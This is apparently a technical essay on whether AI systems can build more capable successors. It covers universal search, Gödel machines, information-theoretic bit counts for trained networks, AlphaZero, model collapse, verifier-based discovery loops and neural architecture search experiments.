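Leonid Levin's universal search, from the 1970s, shows what a short program can do with unlimited time. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The search runs all possible programs side by side, gives each program of l bits a 2⁻ˡ share of the computing time, and checks every answer they produce. If some program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, the search succeeds after about 2ˡ × t steps, plus the time for checking.

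A few lines of code thus match the running time of every specialised program up to a constant factor, but the factor is enormous. If a 50-bit program solves the problem in one second, the search may need about 36 million years. Yampolskiy describes this kind of brute-force self-improvement as optimal in theory but infeasible in practice.

Suppose, though, that the search has finished and the system keeps the program it found. It can now solve the next problem of the same kind in one second, about 10¹⁵ times faster than before. The new program's complexity is at most the sum of the complexities of the search and the original problem, plus a constant, so the theorem about outputs holds.

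*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) uses universal search in a design for a self-improving system. The machine starts with a program for acting in its environment, a second program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, assumptions about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically the total expected reward over the machine's remaining lifetime. The proof searcher tries programs that generate proofs until one proves that switching immediately to some new code would give higher utility than keeping the current code. The machine then makes the switch, which may replace any part of its software, including the proof searcher.

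The utility calculation accounts for the computation used, including the time spent searching for proofs. A successor that does the same work faster can therefore count as an improvement without a longer description. To switch, the machine must prove that switching now is better than keeping its current code and continuing to search for better rewrites, so a small gain may not be enough.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore some real improvements. Some are unprovable, by Gödel's theorem, and others have proofs too long to find with limited time and memory. He suggests that this should not worry us, because people can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. That seems hasty, since engineers routinely adopt changes because they did well in tests, without any proof.

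Legg also proved that, for large enough n, no consistent formal system can prove of any particular predictor that it learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a proof and print the predictor, which would then be far simpler than his theorem allows. He estimated that this limit begins at an n of around 1,000. Beyond that limit, a Gödel machine could not prove that a predictor has this guarantee, but it doesn't need to, because each rewrite requires only a proof that switching is better than not switching.

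The Gödel machine shows that a fixed description length is compatible with a series of provable improvements, but not how many a real machine would find.

### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy also argues by contradiction that a program could already solve any problem it can solve after rewriting itself. He assumes that a program, R₁, cannot solve some problem, and concludes that no change R₁ makes to its own code could enable it to solve it.

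Whether the argument works depends on what "cannot solve" means. If it means "would never solve, however long it ran", the argument is valid for a program without input, because rewriting the code and then running the new code is one long computation by the original program. But under that meaning, the untrained AlphaZero is as good as the trained one.

Suppose instead that "cannot solve" means "cannot solve within an hour". R₁'s own method takes twenty hours per problem, but R₁ can spend ten hours writing a successor, R₂, that solves such a problem in six minutes. R₁ cannot solve a problem within an hour, either directly or by first writing R₂, but R₂ can. So R₁ can build a system that solves problems R₁ cannot, without contradiction.

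The difference grows with the number of problems, because R₁ only has to write R₂ once. For a thousand problems, R₁'s own method takes 20,000 hours, while writing R₂ and then using it takes 110 hours.

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky rejects the inference that a maker's ability limits its product's by pointing out that Einstein's mother need not have been a great physicist. Elsewhere in his survey, Yampolskiy counts solving the same problems faster as a form of improvement, but he also gives a reason to expect such gains to run out. A program that optimises other programs for speed can optimise itself, and he suggests that this might make it 20% faster on the first pass, 3% faster on the second and no faster after a few more. These figures are only illustrative, but gains could run out this way. A system that can only speed up its existing method will eventually reach that method's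 limits and need a different method to go further.

### Measures of ability that leave out time

Two arguments that rank systems by something unrelated to description length reach the same conclusion as the numbered argument, or a similar one.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) and *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) use ordinals, which continue the counting numbers beyond infinity. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1. An idealised agent "knows" everything that its program would eventually list as true, and its intelligence depends on how large an ordinal it can recognise as one. Suppose that agent X creates agent Y, knows Y's code and knows that Y asserts only truths. X can work out from the code every ordinal that Y would ever recognise. Since Y is truthful, X knows that these are all genuine ordinals and can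 describe one larger than any of them, so X ranks above Y.

By this measure, no successor of this kind can be better than its maker. A series of such successors must also end, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* compares this to Darwin's principle that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation.

The conditions are hard to meet, though. Developers do not know that a trained neural network asserts only truths, and neither would an AI that trained one. The result also does not cover a child with two makers who each keep part of its code secret from the other. The ranking does not measure how long an agent needs to recognise anything, so it does not reflect the improvement from R₁ to R₂.

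In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers sets out and answers an objection by the logician Selmer Bringsjord that is based on classes of computation. Bringsjord distinguishes systems that can compute what Turing machines can (M2) from systems that can compute more (M3). An M2 system can never create an M3 system, so he argues that ordinary AI can never lead to an AI far more intelligent than people. He also holds that people are at level M3 and AI is confined to M2, in which case AI could not even match us.

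Many researchers would accept some ceiling of this kind. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) names only two things that no machine could do, however intelligent: transcend the laws of physics and compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. It argues that these two limits are equivalent.

Systems under this ceiling can still differ greatly in ability. Chalmers points out that if people are at level M2, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human being is near the top of the class. Given enough memory, a laptop from the 1990s can compute everything that today's largest data centre can. The class determines which functions a machine could ever compute, but we mostly want a more able system to be faster, more accurate and better at using data.

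Chalmers also doubts the two assumptions behind Bringsjord's argument. He sees little reason to place people at level M3. If nature does contain processes that go beyond Turing machines, an AI that could observe and manipulate them might use them to build an M3 system. The theorem rules out creation only by an AI restricted to its own resources and digital inputs and outputs.

### Von Neumann's threshold and introspection

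Von Neumann's threshold, above which automata can build others more complicated than themselves, is consistent with premise 1 if we count the constructor's instructions as part of the parent. The offspring's algorithmic complexity is then at most the sum of the constructor's and the instructions' complexities, plus a constant. Any further complexity has to come from changes to the instructions, and von Neumann compared random changes of this kind to mutations in living things.

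Zhang and colleagues propose that language models face an analogous threshold and that crossing it requires introspection, meaning the ability of a system to simulate its own operations and make targeted changes to itself. They build on Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain and use its own complete text. A simple example is the quine, a short program that prints its own source code. Zhang and colleagues construct a program that goes further and runs a copy of itself inside a simulated computer.

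Their construction partly answers Yampolskiy's objection that a system would need all of its memory to model itself and would have none left to record the result. A program does not need to store a second full-length copy of itself, because it can generate its text from a compact description. But running the simulation still takes extra time and working memory, so the objection stands for a machine whose memory is already full.

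Zhang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible modification, whether it is an improvement. They review experiments on how well language models monitor, predict and correct themselves, and conclude that current models show only "quasi-introspection". They present the threshold as a hypothesis and suggest that introspection may be necessary for complete and autonomous self-improvement within their formal setting.

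The hypothesis is most plausible for a system that edits itself, since changing a part at random is likely to do damage. It is less plausible for a system that writes a successor from scratch. People design AI systems without being able to inspect their own neurons, and an AI could likewise write a new training program without access to its own weights. Chalmers replied similarly to the engineer Igor Aleksander, who had argued that designing a system more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers wrote that methods such as artificial evolution and machine learning may reach intelligence by a route quite different from our own.

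## Experiments on training loops with and without outside information

According to premise 2, the people who design an AI determine its algorithmic complexity. This is true, up to a small constant, of a hand-written program that runs without input. A neural network also learns from training data, and we can estimate how many bits the design and the data each supply.

### Counting the bits

We can describe a set of trained weights exactly either by copying out the file or by giving the designers' code, the training data and any random numbers used in training. The algorithmic complexity of the weights can't exceed the length of the shorter description by more than a constant.

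A file of 7 billion weights at 16 bits each has 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits. Ten megabytes, a generous allowance for the designers' code, is 8 × 10⁷ bits, about 1,400 times fewer. Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat*, a complete set of code for training a small chatbot and talking to it in a browser, has 8,304 lines and 333,989 characters, or 2.7 million bits, not counting the libraries it relies on (Karpathy, 2025). Karpathy used it to train a model with 1.9 billion weights on 38 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At his figure of 4.8 characters per token, the training text was more than half a million times as long as the code.

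*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes larger language models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, for which the Allen Institute for AI released all the code, training data and intermediate versions. Anyone could therefore write out the recipe, but it would be very long. The first stage of training alone used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ bits of text at four characters per token. Even compressed a hundredfold, this text would be longer than the file of the 7-billion-weight model, so the file gives the better upper limit on that model's algorithmic complexity.

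In other cases the recipe is much shorter than the file, as with a chess program that learns only from its own games or an untrained network whose weights come from a pseudo-random generator. File size alone therefore can't show that a network contains more information than its designers' code. To show that, we need a lower limit on the information in the network.

### How much the weights can hold

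*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much data a language model can store. The researchers trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Such a sequence contains 704 bits and has no pattern, so a model can predict it only by storing it. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode the dataset with the model's help, and subtracted this from the number needed without the model. The difference is the amount the model stored. As they enlarged the dataset, this amount rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

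A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, nine times the length of nanochat's code. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit precision doubled the length of the file but raised the average capacity across models by only about 9%, from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

This is a lower limit on algorithmic complexity. Suppose the weights shorten the description of a random dataset by M bits. If the weights had a description much shorter than M bits, we could combine it with the encoded dataset to describe random data in fewer bits than is possible. Strictly, this argument requires truly random data, whereas experimenters usually use a pseudo-random generator. But training has no realistic way of discovering the generator, and the models would presumably store coin flips just as well.

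Morris and colleagues' main estimate of capacity is 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, 7 billion weights could hold 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, about 300 times as much as ten megabytes of code. This is an extrapolation, because they measured models with 100,000 to 20 million weights.

Other measurements differ, but not by enough to change the comparison. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.785 bits per weight for another family of language models. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports 1.7 for a model of time series and 1.0 for a model of images. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the published estimates for language models at 2 to 4. It also estimates the number of weights in a closed commercial model from the facts the model can recall.

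Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that most earlier estimates are too low because the experimenters trained too briefly and tuned too little. They cite Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models stored 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In their own experiments, each fact appeared up to 40,000 times, and the number of facts a model could memorise grew exponentially with its width (the length of the vectors it computes with). A network of fixed size still can't store more bits than the length of the file that holds it. Their networks also contained a table with one row per entity, which grew with the number of facts.

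| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| nanochat's code, without libraries | 2.7 × 10⁶ |
| Ten megabytes of code | 8 × 10⁷ |
| Capacity of 7 billion weights at 0.785 bits each | 5.5 × 10⁹ |
| Capacity of 7 billion weights at 3.6 bits each | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| File of 7 billion weights at 16 bits each | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Olmo 3's pretraining text, uncompressed | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |

Capacity is the most information the weights can hold, and a particular model may hold less. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text stored details of individual passages until they reached capacity, then stored fewer as they learned patterns common to many passages. We don't know the algorithmic complexity of any large language model. But the same code would produce weights with a very short description if trained on a file of zeros, and weights whose shortest description takes billions of bits if trained on random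 text. The designers set only the upper limit on what the weights hold, and in nanochat they can raise it by changing one number on the command line.

A defender of the argument could reply that people wrote the data too. Even if Premise 2 covered both the code and the data, it would fail for any system that can collect new data after its designers have finished. The reply does point to a gap in the bit count, though, because random strings fill the weights without making a model better at anything.

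### The genome and what people learn

Mahoney's figures for human learning, 10⁷ bits in the genes and 10⁹ bits in the brain, allow a similar comparison. If we treat evolution as the designer and the genome as its code, an adult has acquired a hundred times more information than the design contained, so premise 2 fails for people as well.

Mahoney's figures are rough. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or 6 × 10⁹ bits at two bits each, which is more than his estimate of what a person learns. His much smaller figure for the genome presumably leaves out DNA that doesn't matter or compresses well. If a tenth of the genome is needed, the hundredfold gap shrinks to less than a factor of two. The comparison is firmer for language models because we know exactly how long the code is. Networks also store information far more densely than the brain, which by his estimate uses 10¹⁵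 synapses (connections between neurons) to store 10⁹ bits, or a million synapses per bit.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a network architecture and a training program, but no human games. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the one the network rated most likely. AlphaZero plays against itself using the search, then adjusts the network's weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its forecasts closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

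*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play and reached superhuman play at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours, beating a world-champion program in each game. The chess program, Stockfish, examined 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero 80,000, according to the preprint, so AlphaZero's advantage came from evaluating positions better. In the version published in *Science*, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues contrast AlphaZero with the strongest conventional programs, whose evaluation functions human experts had refined by hand over several decades.

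AlphaZero therefore won with less human knowledge of the game in its code. In a second example, the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaZero was slightly stronger at Go than its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, even though only AlphaGo Zero exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game.

If AlphaZero's random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, it is a closed system like the self-taught chess program described earlier, and its weights are hardly more complex than its code and the game rules. A real run on thousands of chips is also affected by random variations in timing, which add complexity but presumably no skill. Premise 2 is therefore nearly true of AlphaZero, yet it improved from random play to a superhuman level by computation alone.

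The rules of each game act as an outside test, because the network can't change what counts as a win. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, makes this point about self-play in general. He adds that a program can also improve code if the score is a measured running time, or get better at proving theorems if a proof checker rejects invalid steps. He thinks general self-improvement is harder, because a system that gets better across many fields would also need better tests, and the more of the testing it does itself, the more easily it can mistake agreement with itself for success.

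### Digital evolution in Avida

Avida is a computer world in which short programs copy themselves, with occasional random errors, and compete for computing time. Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used it in 2003 to study how complex features evolve. Their starting program could only copy itself. They gave extra computing time to any descendant that performed one of nine logical operations on numbers from its environment, and more time for harder operations. The hardest, called EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and marks the places where they agree. The programs' only built-in logical instruction was NAND (true unless both inputs are true), so a program had to combine several steps to perform EQU.

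EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations that were rewarded for partial progress, and in none of another 50 that were rewarded only for EQU. Both groups had the same kind of random variation and a test that the programs couldn't change. When a test rewards only the finished result, selection can't favour progress toward it until the result appears by chance.

How this bears on premise 1 depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If the system is only the first self-copying program, the mutations and rewards came from outside, so its descendants could become both more complex and more able. If the system is the whole simulation, including a pseudo-random generator that supplies the mutations, nothing came from outside, and the logarithmic limit on closed systems applies to every descendant. Mahoney's question left out evolution of this kind, but Avida is relevant to real AI development,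 where nothing prevents a system from testing its successors against the world.

### Loops that imitate their own output

A model can also train its successor to imitate the text or images that the model generates. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published experiments on such loops in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new set of articles, trained the next model on those, and so on. The models' predictions of real articles got worse over the generations. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Rare cases disappeared first, as they also did in simpler statistical models. Shumailov and colleagues called this decline "model collapse".

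In their loop, each generation's data replaced the data of the one before. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared this with keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. Replacing the data made the models steadily worse, as in the earlier experiments, but the error stayed bounded when the data accumulated. For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data is replaced, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its initial value if the data accumulates.

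Accumulating data works even though the original data make up a shrinking share of the total. If each generation adds as much data as there was originally, the original share is a half for the first successor, a third for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on towards zero.

Zenil finds the same pattern in later studies. Replacing all the real data with generated data can cause collapse or the loss of rare cases. Mixing the two can limit errors under certain conditions, and correcting the generated samples before training can stabilise the loop. He sees no contradiction between these findings, because the loops follow different rules.

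Developers now routinely train models on generated text. Ettinger and colleagues trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 on examples that include generated solutions with long chains of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a checking procedure could verify. They report gains at every stage, but warn that if the earlier training data contain the test questions, training with meaningless rewards can be as effective as training with real ones. In that case, the score rises because the model recalls something it already stored, and the loop has added little.

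### Why copying does not improve a model

To see what a loop without an outside test can do at best, Zenil assumes perfect training on unlimited data. A model with distribution Q generates text, and we train a successor with distribution R to predict it. The successor's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts, is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term, the entropy of Q, is the unpredictability of the text itself, which training can't reduce. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far R's predictions differ from Q's. It is zero if R = Q and positive otherwise, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. If a model assigns a fair coin a 70% chance of landing heads, its ideal successor will also assign heads a 70% chance, however many generated coin flips it trains on. Any improvement has to come from another objective or another source of data.

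Real samples are finite, and copying from them destroys variety. Zenil measures the diversity of a distribution as V = 1 − Σqᵢ², the probability that two random draws from it give different outcomes. Suppose we draw N samples and use their frequencies as the next distribution. If we draw twice from the new distribution, there is a 1/N chance of picking the same sample both times, in which case the outcomes match. Otherwise, we have picked two separate samples from the old distribution, which differ with probability V. The expected diversity is therefore (1 − 1/N)V, so each generation loses an average of 1/N of the remaining diversity. If the sample size stays fixed, a single outcome, determined by chance, eventually takes over.

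Resampling reduces diversity slowly when samples are large. Diversity halves after about 690 generations with 1,000 samples, and after about 690,000 with a million. Shumailov's language models deteriorated within ten generations, so resampling was probably not the main cause. Real models also learn imperfectly, and each generation learns the previous one's mistakes as if they were facts.

Outside data can correct these errors. In Zenil's model, each successor is a mixture of the true distribution P and the current model:

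Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Here αₜ is the outside share at generation t, and each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αₜ. If the share is 1/(t + 2) (½, ⅓, ¼, …), the fraction of the original error left after t generations is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1). If the share is 1/(t + 2)² (1/4, 1/9, 1/16, …), the remaining fraction is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which never falls below one half.

| Generations | Error left with shares of 1/(t + 2) | Error left with shares of 1/(t + 2)² |
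|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

Both shares shrink to zero, but the sum of the first series grows without limit, while the sum of the second never exceeds about 0.645. The first series also matches the share of original data under accumulation. The match isn't exact, because the rest of an accumulated training set comes from all earlier models, not only the latest, and the original data are a fixed sample, not the true distribution.

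With finite samples, Zenil adds the condition that N × αₜ, roughly the number of outside examples in each generation, must grow without limit, where N is the generation's sample size. For example, the hundredth successor could use 101 outside examples out of about 10,200, and a later one 1,000 out of a million. Although the share of outside examples falls, their number rises, and in this model the error disappears.

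These results replace two stronger claims in the first version of Zenil's paper. The first was that a loop must collapse whenever its share of outside data shrinks to zero, which the 1/(t + 2) schedule contradicts. The second was that finite sampling steadily reduces diversity in any such loop, whatever the architecture. The revised version limits the second claim to pure resampling and notes that a distribution already concentrated on one outcome has no diversity left to lose. It also notes that a proof checker or an experiment can correct a model without supplying any of its training data.

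### Conditions for discovery

The loop that AI developers use for mathematics and programming combines generation with testing. A model generates candidates, a verifier accepts or rejects them, the system stores those it accepts, and the model trains on the store. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, ask when such a loop will find everything valid in some field, such as every correct proof up to a given length. Assuming that the set of valid items is finite and that the store contains no errors at the start, they prove that four conditions are enough:

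- The system never loses a valid item once it has stored it.
- For every valid item the system has not yet found, the chances of generating it in each round add up to infinity.
- The verifier accepts each valid item with at least some fixed minimum probability.
- The verifier never accepts an invalid item.

The second condition resembles Zenil's requirement for outside shares. Suppose the system generates one candidate per round and the verifier always accepts a particular proof when it is generated. If, after t rounds, the chance of generating that proof in the next round is 1/(t + 2), the probability that it is still missing after t rounds is 1/(t + 1), as in the middle column of the table. If the chance is instead 1/(t + 2)², the system has a 50% probability of never finding the proof.

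Training on accepted items can make the chances of finding new ones shrink even faster. Suppose each round doubles the probability of a stored item relative to one the system hasn't found. After 20 rounds, the unfound item is about a million times less likely, relative to the stored one, than it was at the start, and the system may never generate it. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that this lock-in disappears if each update also pulls the model back towards a fixed base distribution, such as the original pretrained model or replayed original data. The probability of each item then stays within a constant factor of its base value. Keeping the original data thus helps discovery as well as preventing collapse, at least in a mathematical model that they describe as much simpler than real network training.

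Violating the fourth condition has a delayed effect. Suppose half of all candidates are invalid and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of those. While 10% of candidates are new and valid, about 5% of the new entries in the store are errors. Once the easy discoveries are used up and only 0.1% of candidates are new and valid, about 83% of new entries are errors, even though the verifier hasn't changed. To keep errors at 5%, the verifier could wrongly accept only about 0.01% of invalid candidates. A proof checker can come close to that, but a laboratory test or a language model acting as a judge usually can't.

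New discoveries also require more and more attempts, even when verification is perfect. If the chance of generating the jth most likely item is proportional to 1/jᵅ, with α greater than 1, the number of attempts needed to find D different items grows in proportion to Dᵅ. For α = 2, finding ten times as many items takes a hundred times as many attempts, because the model keeps repeating items it has already found.

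Finally, the loop can't find an item that the model has no chance of generating. If retraining never extends the range of things the model can generate, the loop's discoveries stay within that range, and the pull towards a base distribution doesn't help with items that the base distribution also excludes. Avestimehr and colleagues suggest extending the range through random mutation, new combinations of known items and human guidance. A neural network gives almost any text some tiny probability, so its practical range is what it can generate with the computation available.

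## Experiments in automated machine learning, 2016 to 2023

In the training loops described so far, people fixed the architecture and the training program, and only the weights changed. Automated machine learning (AutoML) lets a program make some of those design choices. Its best-known branch, neural architecture search (NAS), looks for a good architecture within a set of allowed designs called the search space. Most of the prominent searches before 2023 came from Google. In several of them, a learning system designed another learning system that matched or beat the best human designs of the time.

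### A network that designs networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le trained a small neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. They first applied it to CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of object. The networks it described were convolutional, meaning each layer slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each point. The search repeated five steps.

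1. The controller writes a design, one choice at a time. For each layer it picks a filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each), a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), and which earlier layers feed into this one.
2. A program builds that network and trains it on 45,000 images, going through them 50 times.
3. The program tests the network on 5,000 images kept out of training. The reward is the cube of the best accuracy in the last five passes.
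4. The reward adjusts the controller's weights, so that good choices become more likely.
5. The controller writes new designs. After every 1,600 networks, the designs grow by two layers.

Step 4 uses reinforcement learning, because nobody can tell the controller which design would have been right. For a batch of m designs, the change in the controller's weights is proportional to

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | earlier choices) × (Rₖ − b)

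Here aₜ is the tth choice in design k, P is the probability the controller gave that choice, Rₖ is the design's reward, and b is a running average of recent rewards. Suppose b is 0.729, the cube of 90%. A network with 92% accuracy gets a reward of 0.779, so the bracket is positive and every choice in that design becomes more likely. A network with 88% accuracy gets 0.681, so its choices become less likely.

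Zoph and Le supplied the possible filter sizes, the activation function (the simple function that a network applies to each number between layers), the training settings and the schedule for adding layers. They trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). A later Google paper says this took 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, while the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks.

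| Network | Weights (millions) | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Search over filters and connections only | 4.2 | 5.50% |
| Search that also chose how far filters move | 2.5 | 6.01% |
| Search with two pooling layers, which shrink the image | 7.1 | 4.47% |
| The same design with 40 filters added to every layer | 37.4 | 3.65% |
| DenseNet, designed by people | 27.2 | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC, designed by people | 25.6 | 3.46% |

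The controller's choices mattered, since the first design's error rose from 5.50% to 7.97% when Zoph and Le removed all the connections that skip layers. But the search alone did not match the best human designs. Error fell from 4.47% to 3.65% after Zoph and Le widened every layer by hand, a reduction nine times as large as the final lead over the first DenseNet.

Their second task was to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies at each word to update its memory. The standard cell was the LSTM, which people had designed in the 1990s. The controller filled in a tree of steps, choosing addition or multiplication and one of four activation functions at each. It tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible designs. The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0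 for the previous best model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

The controller was itself an LSTM, so it had designed a cell that outperformed the type it was built from. Zoph and Le tested the new cell in language modelling and translation but did not try it in the controller. They added it to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, but it has little use today because the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, has since replaced recurrent networks in language models.

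### NASNet and AmoebaNet

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, reduced the computation needed for the search by narrowing it. The best hand-designed networks repeated the same small motif many times, so the researchers had the controller design only the motif, which they called a cell, and stacked copies of it. One kind of cell kept the height and width of its input, and another halved them. The controller built each cell from five blocks, and for each block it picked two inputs, an operation for each, and a way to combine the results.

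Researchers chose the 13 operations available to the search because they were common in published networks. They also set the outer structure, the number of cells and the number of filters. The search ran on 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. The researchers then trained the best design, NASNet, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. It classified 82.7% correctly, 1.2 points above the best published hand-designed network, with 28% less computation. SENet, a hand-designed network that was still unpublished, also reached 82.7% but used 146 million weights, compared with NASNet's 89 million.

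In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) replaced the controller with evolution and searched almost the same space of designs. They began with 100 random designs. In each cycle, their program drew 25 designs at random, copied the most accurate with one small random change, trained the copy, added it to the population and deleted the oldest member. Training is noisy, so a mediocre design sometimes scores well by luck. Because every member is soon deleted, a design can persist only if its copies also train well.

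The search that produced AmoebaNet trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. AmoebaNet reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet at about the same size as NASNet. Enlarging it from 87 million to 469 million weights raised its accuracy to 83.9% but took four and a half times as much computation per image. Most of AmoebaNet's margin over NASNet therefore came from its larger size rather than a better design.

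Both networks have largely dropped out of use. The review *Automated Deep Learning* (2021) reports the criticism that such cells run slowly because they have too many parallel branches. The method of searching for a cell and stacking copies of it lasted longer. Researchers still use a reduced version of NASNet's search space, introduced with the DARTS method, and *SQUAD* (2026) describes it as a standard setting.

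### Random choice from the same space

*DARTS* (2018) trains a single network that mixes every candidate operation on every connection, instead of training thousands of separate networks. It adjusts the proportions of the mixture along with the weights, then keeps the strongest operations. A search took about five GPU-days. A low error after such a short search could mean that the method searches well, or that almost any design in the space is good.

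Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested two ways of drawing designs at random from the DARTS space and keeping the best, giving these methods about as much computation as DARTS. With early stopping, they trained hundreds of random designs briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times longer, and repeated the process. With weight sharing, they trained a single set of weights for all designs, used it to score thousands of candidates, and trained a few finalists from scratch.

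| Method | CIFAR-10 error (average) | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, published | 2.76% | 55.7 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |
| Random designs with weight sharing | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| Random designs with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |

On Penn Treebank, random search with weight sharing beat DARTS. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the random search with different random seeds, its perplexity worsened to 56.5, so chance affected the result more than the choice of method did. None of the twelve recent architecture search papers they checked provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

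Their figures also show that the controller's recurrent cell was soon overtaken. By then, a carefully trained LSTM with 24 million weights had reached a perplexity of 57.3 (lower is better), against 64.0 for Zoph and Le's cell with 25 million, so better training of an old human design had gained more than the search did. Another LSTM, with a modified output layer, had reached 54.4, better than any searched cell in the comparison.

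Li and Talwalkar's random methods still selected the best of many candidates. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) removed that selection in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*. For each combination of eight search methods and five image datasets, they used the method to find eight designs, drew eight more at random from the same space, trained all of them in the same way, and compared the two groups' averages. The searched designs did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons and better by more than 1.5% in only two. Only one of the eight methods beat the random designs on all five datasets.

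Yang and colleagues then fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. The worst classified 96.18% of images correctly, the best 97.56%, and the mean was 97.03%. Some of that spread was chance, since retraining the same design with different random numbers changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39. Using a deliberately poor set of operations lowered the average by only 0.18 points. Changes to the training recipe, such as altering the training images or training for longer, moved accuracy by more than three points, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69.

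In these experiments, most of the quality came from the people who had built the search space and the training recipe. The result does not cover every search, because Yang and colleagues tested only methods that took less than four GPU-days. NASNet's and AmoebaNet's developers both reported that their searches beat random choice in a larger space. The NASNet controller's best design was more than one point ahead of the best random one after a short training run. But Zoph and colleagues found this gap smaller than in the 2016 experiments, and took that as a sign that they had constructed the space well.

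### Counting the bits of choice

We can express this division of labour in bits. A cell in the DARTS space has four nodes, each of which takes inputs from two earlier points and applies one of seven operations to each input. The four nodes have 1, 3, 6 and 10 possible pairs of inputs, which gives 180 × 7⁸, or about 10⁹ cells. A design needs two kinds of cell, so there are about 10¹⁸ designs, and specifying one takes about 60 bits.

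Suppose we draw 12,800 designs from this space with a pseudo-random generator, train them all and keep the best. Zoph and Le trained the same number in a different space. The generator fixes the list before training starts, so identifying the winner on the list takes at most log₂ 12,800 = 13.6 bits. The generator sets the other 46 bits of the winning design arbitrarily.

We can use the 214 random designs to estimate how much those 13.6 bits improve accuracy. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If accuracies in the whole space follow a bell curve, we would expect the best of 12,800 designs to lie about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, at roughly 97.9%. The search would then gain 0.9 points over a design picked at random, less than a third of the difference the training recipe can make.

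A controller that learns can take in more than 13.6 bits because early scores influence later designs, but the length of the design still limits how many. In Zoph and Le's first experiment, each layer had 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 options, or 6 bits, and each pair of layers needed one more bit to say whether they were connected. A 15-layer network therefore takes 90 + 105 = 195 bits to describe, about 24 characters of text.

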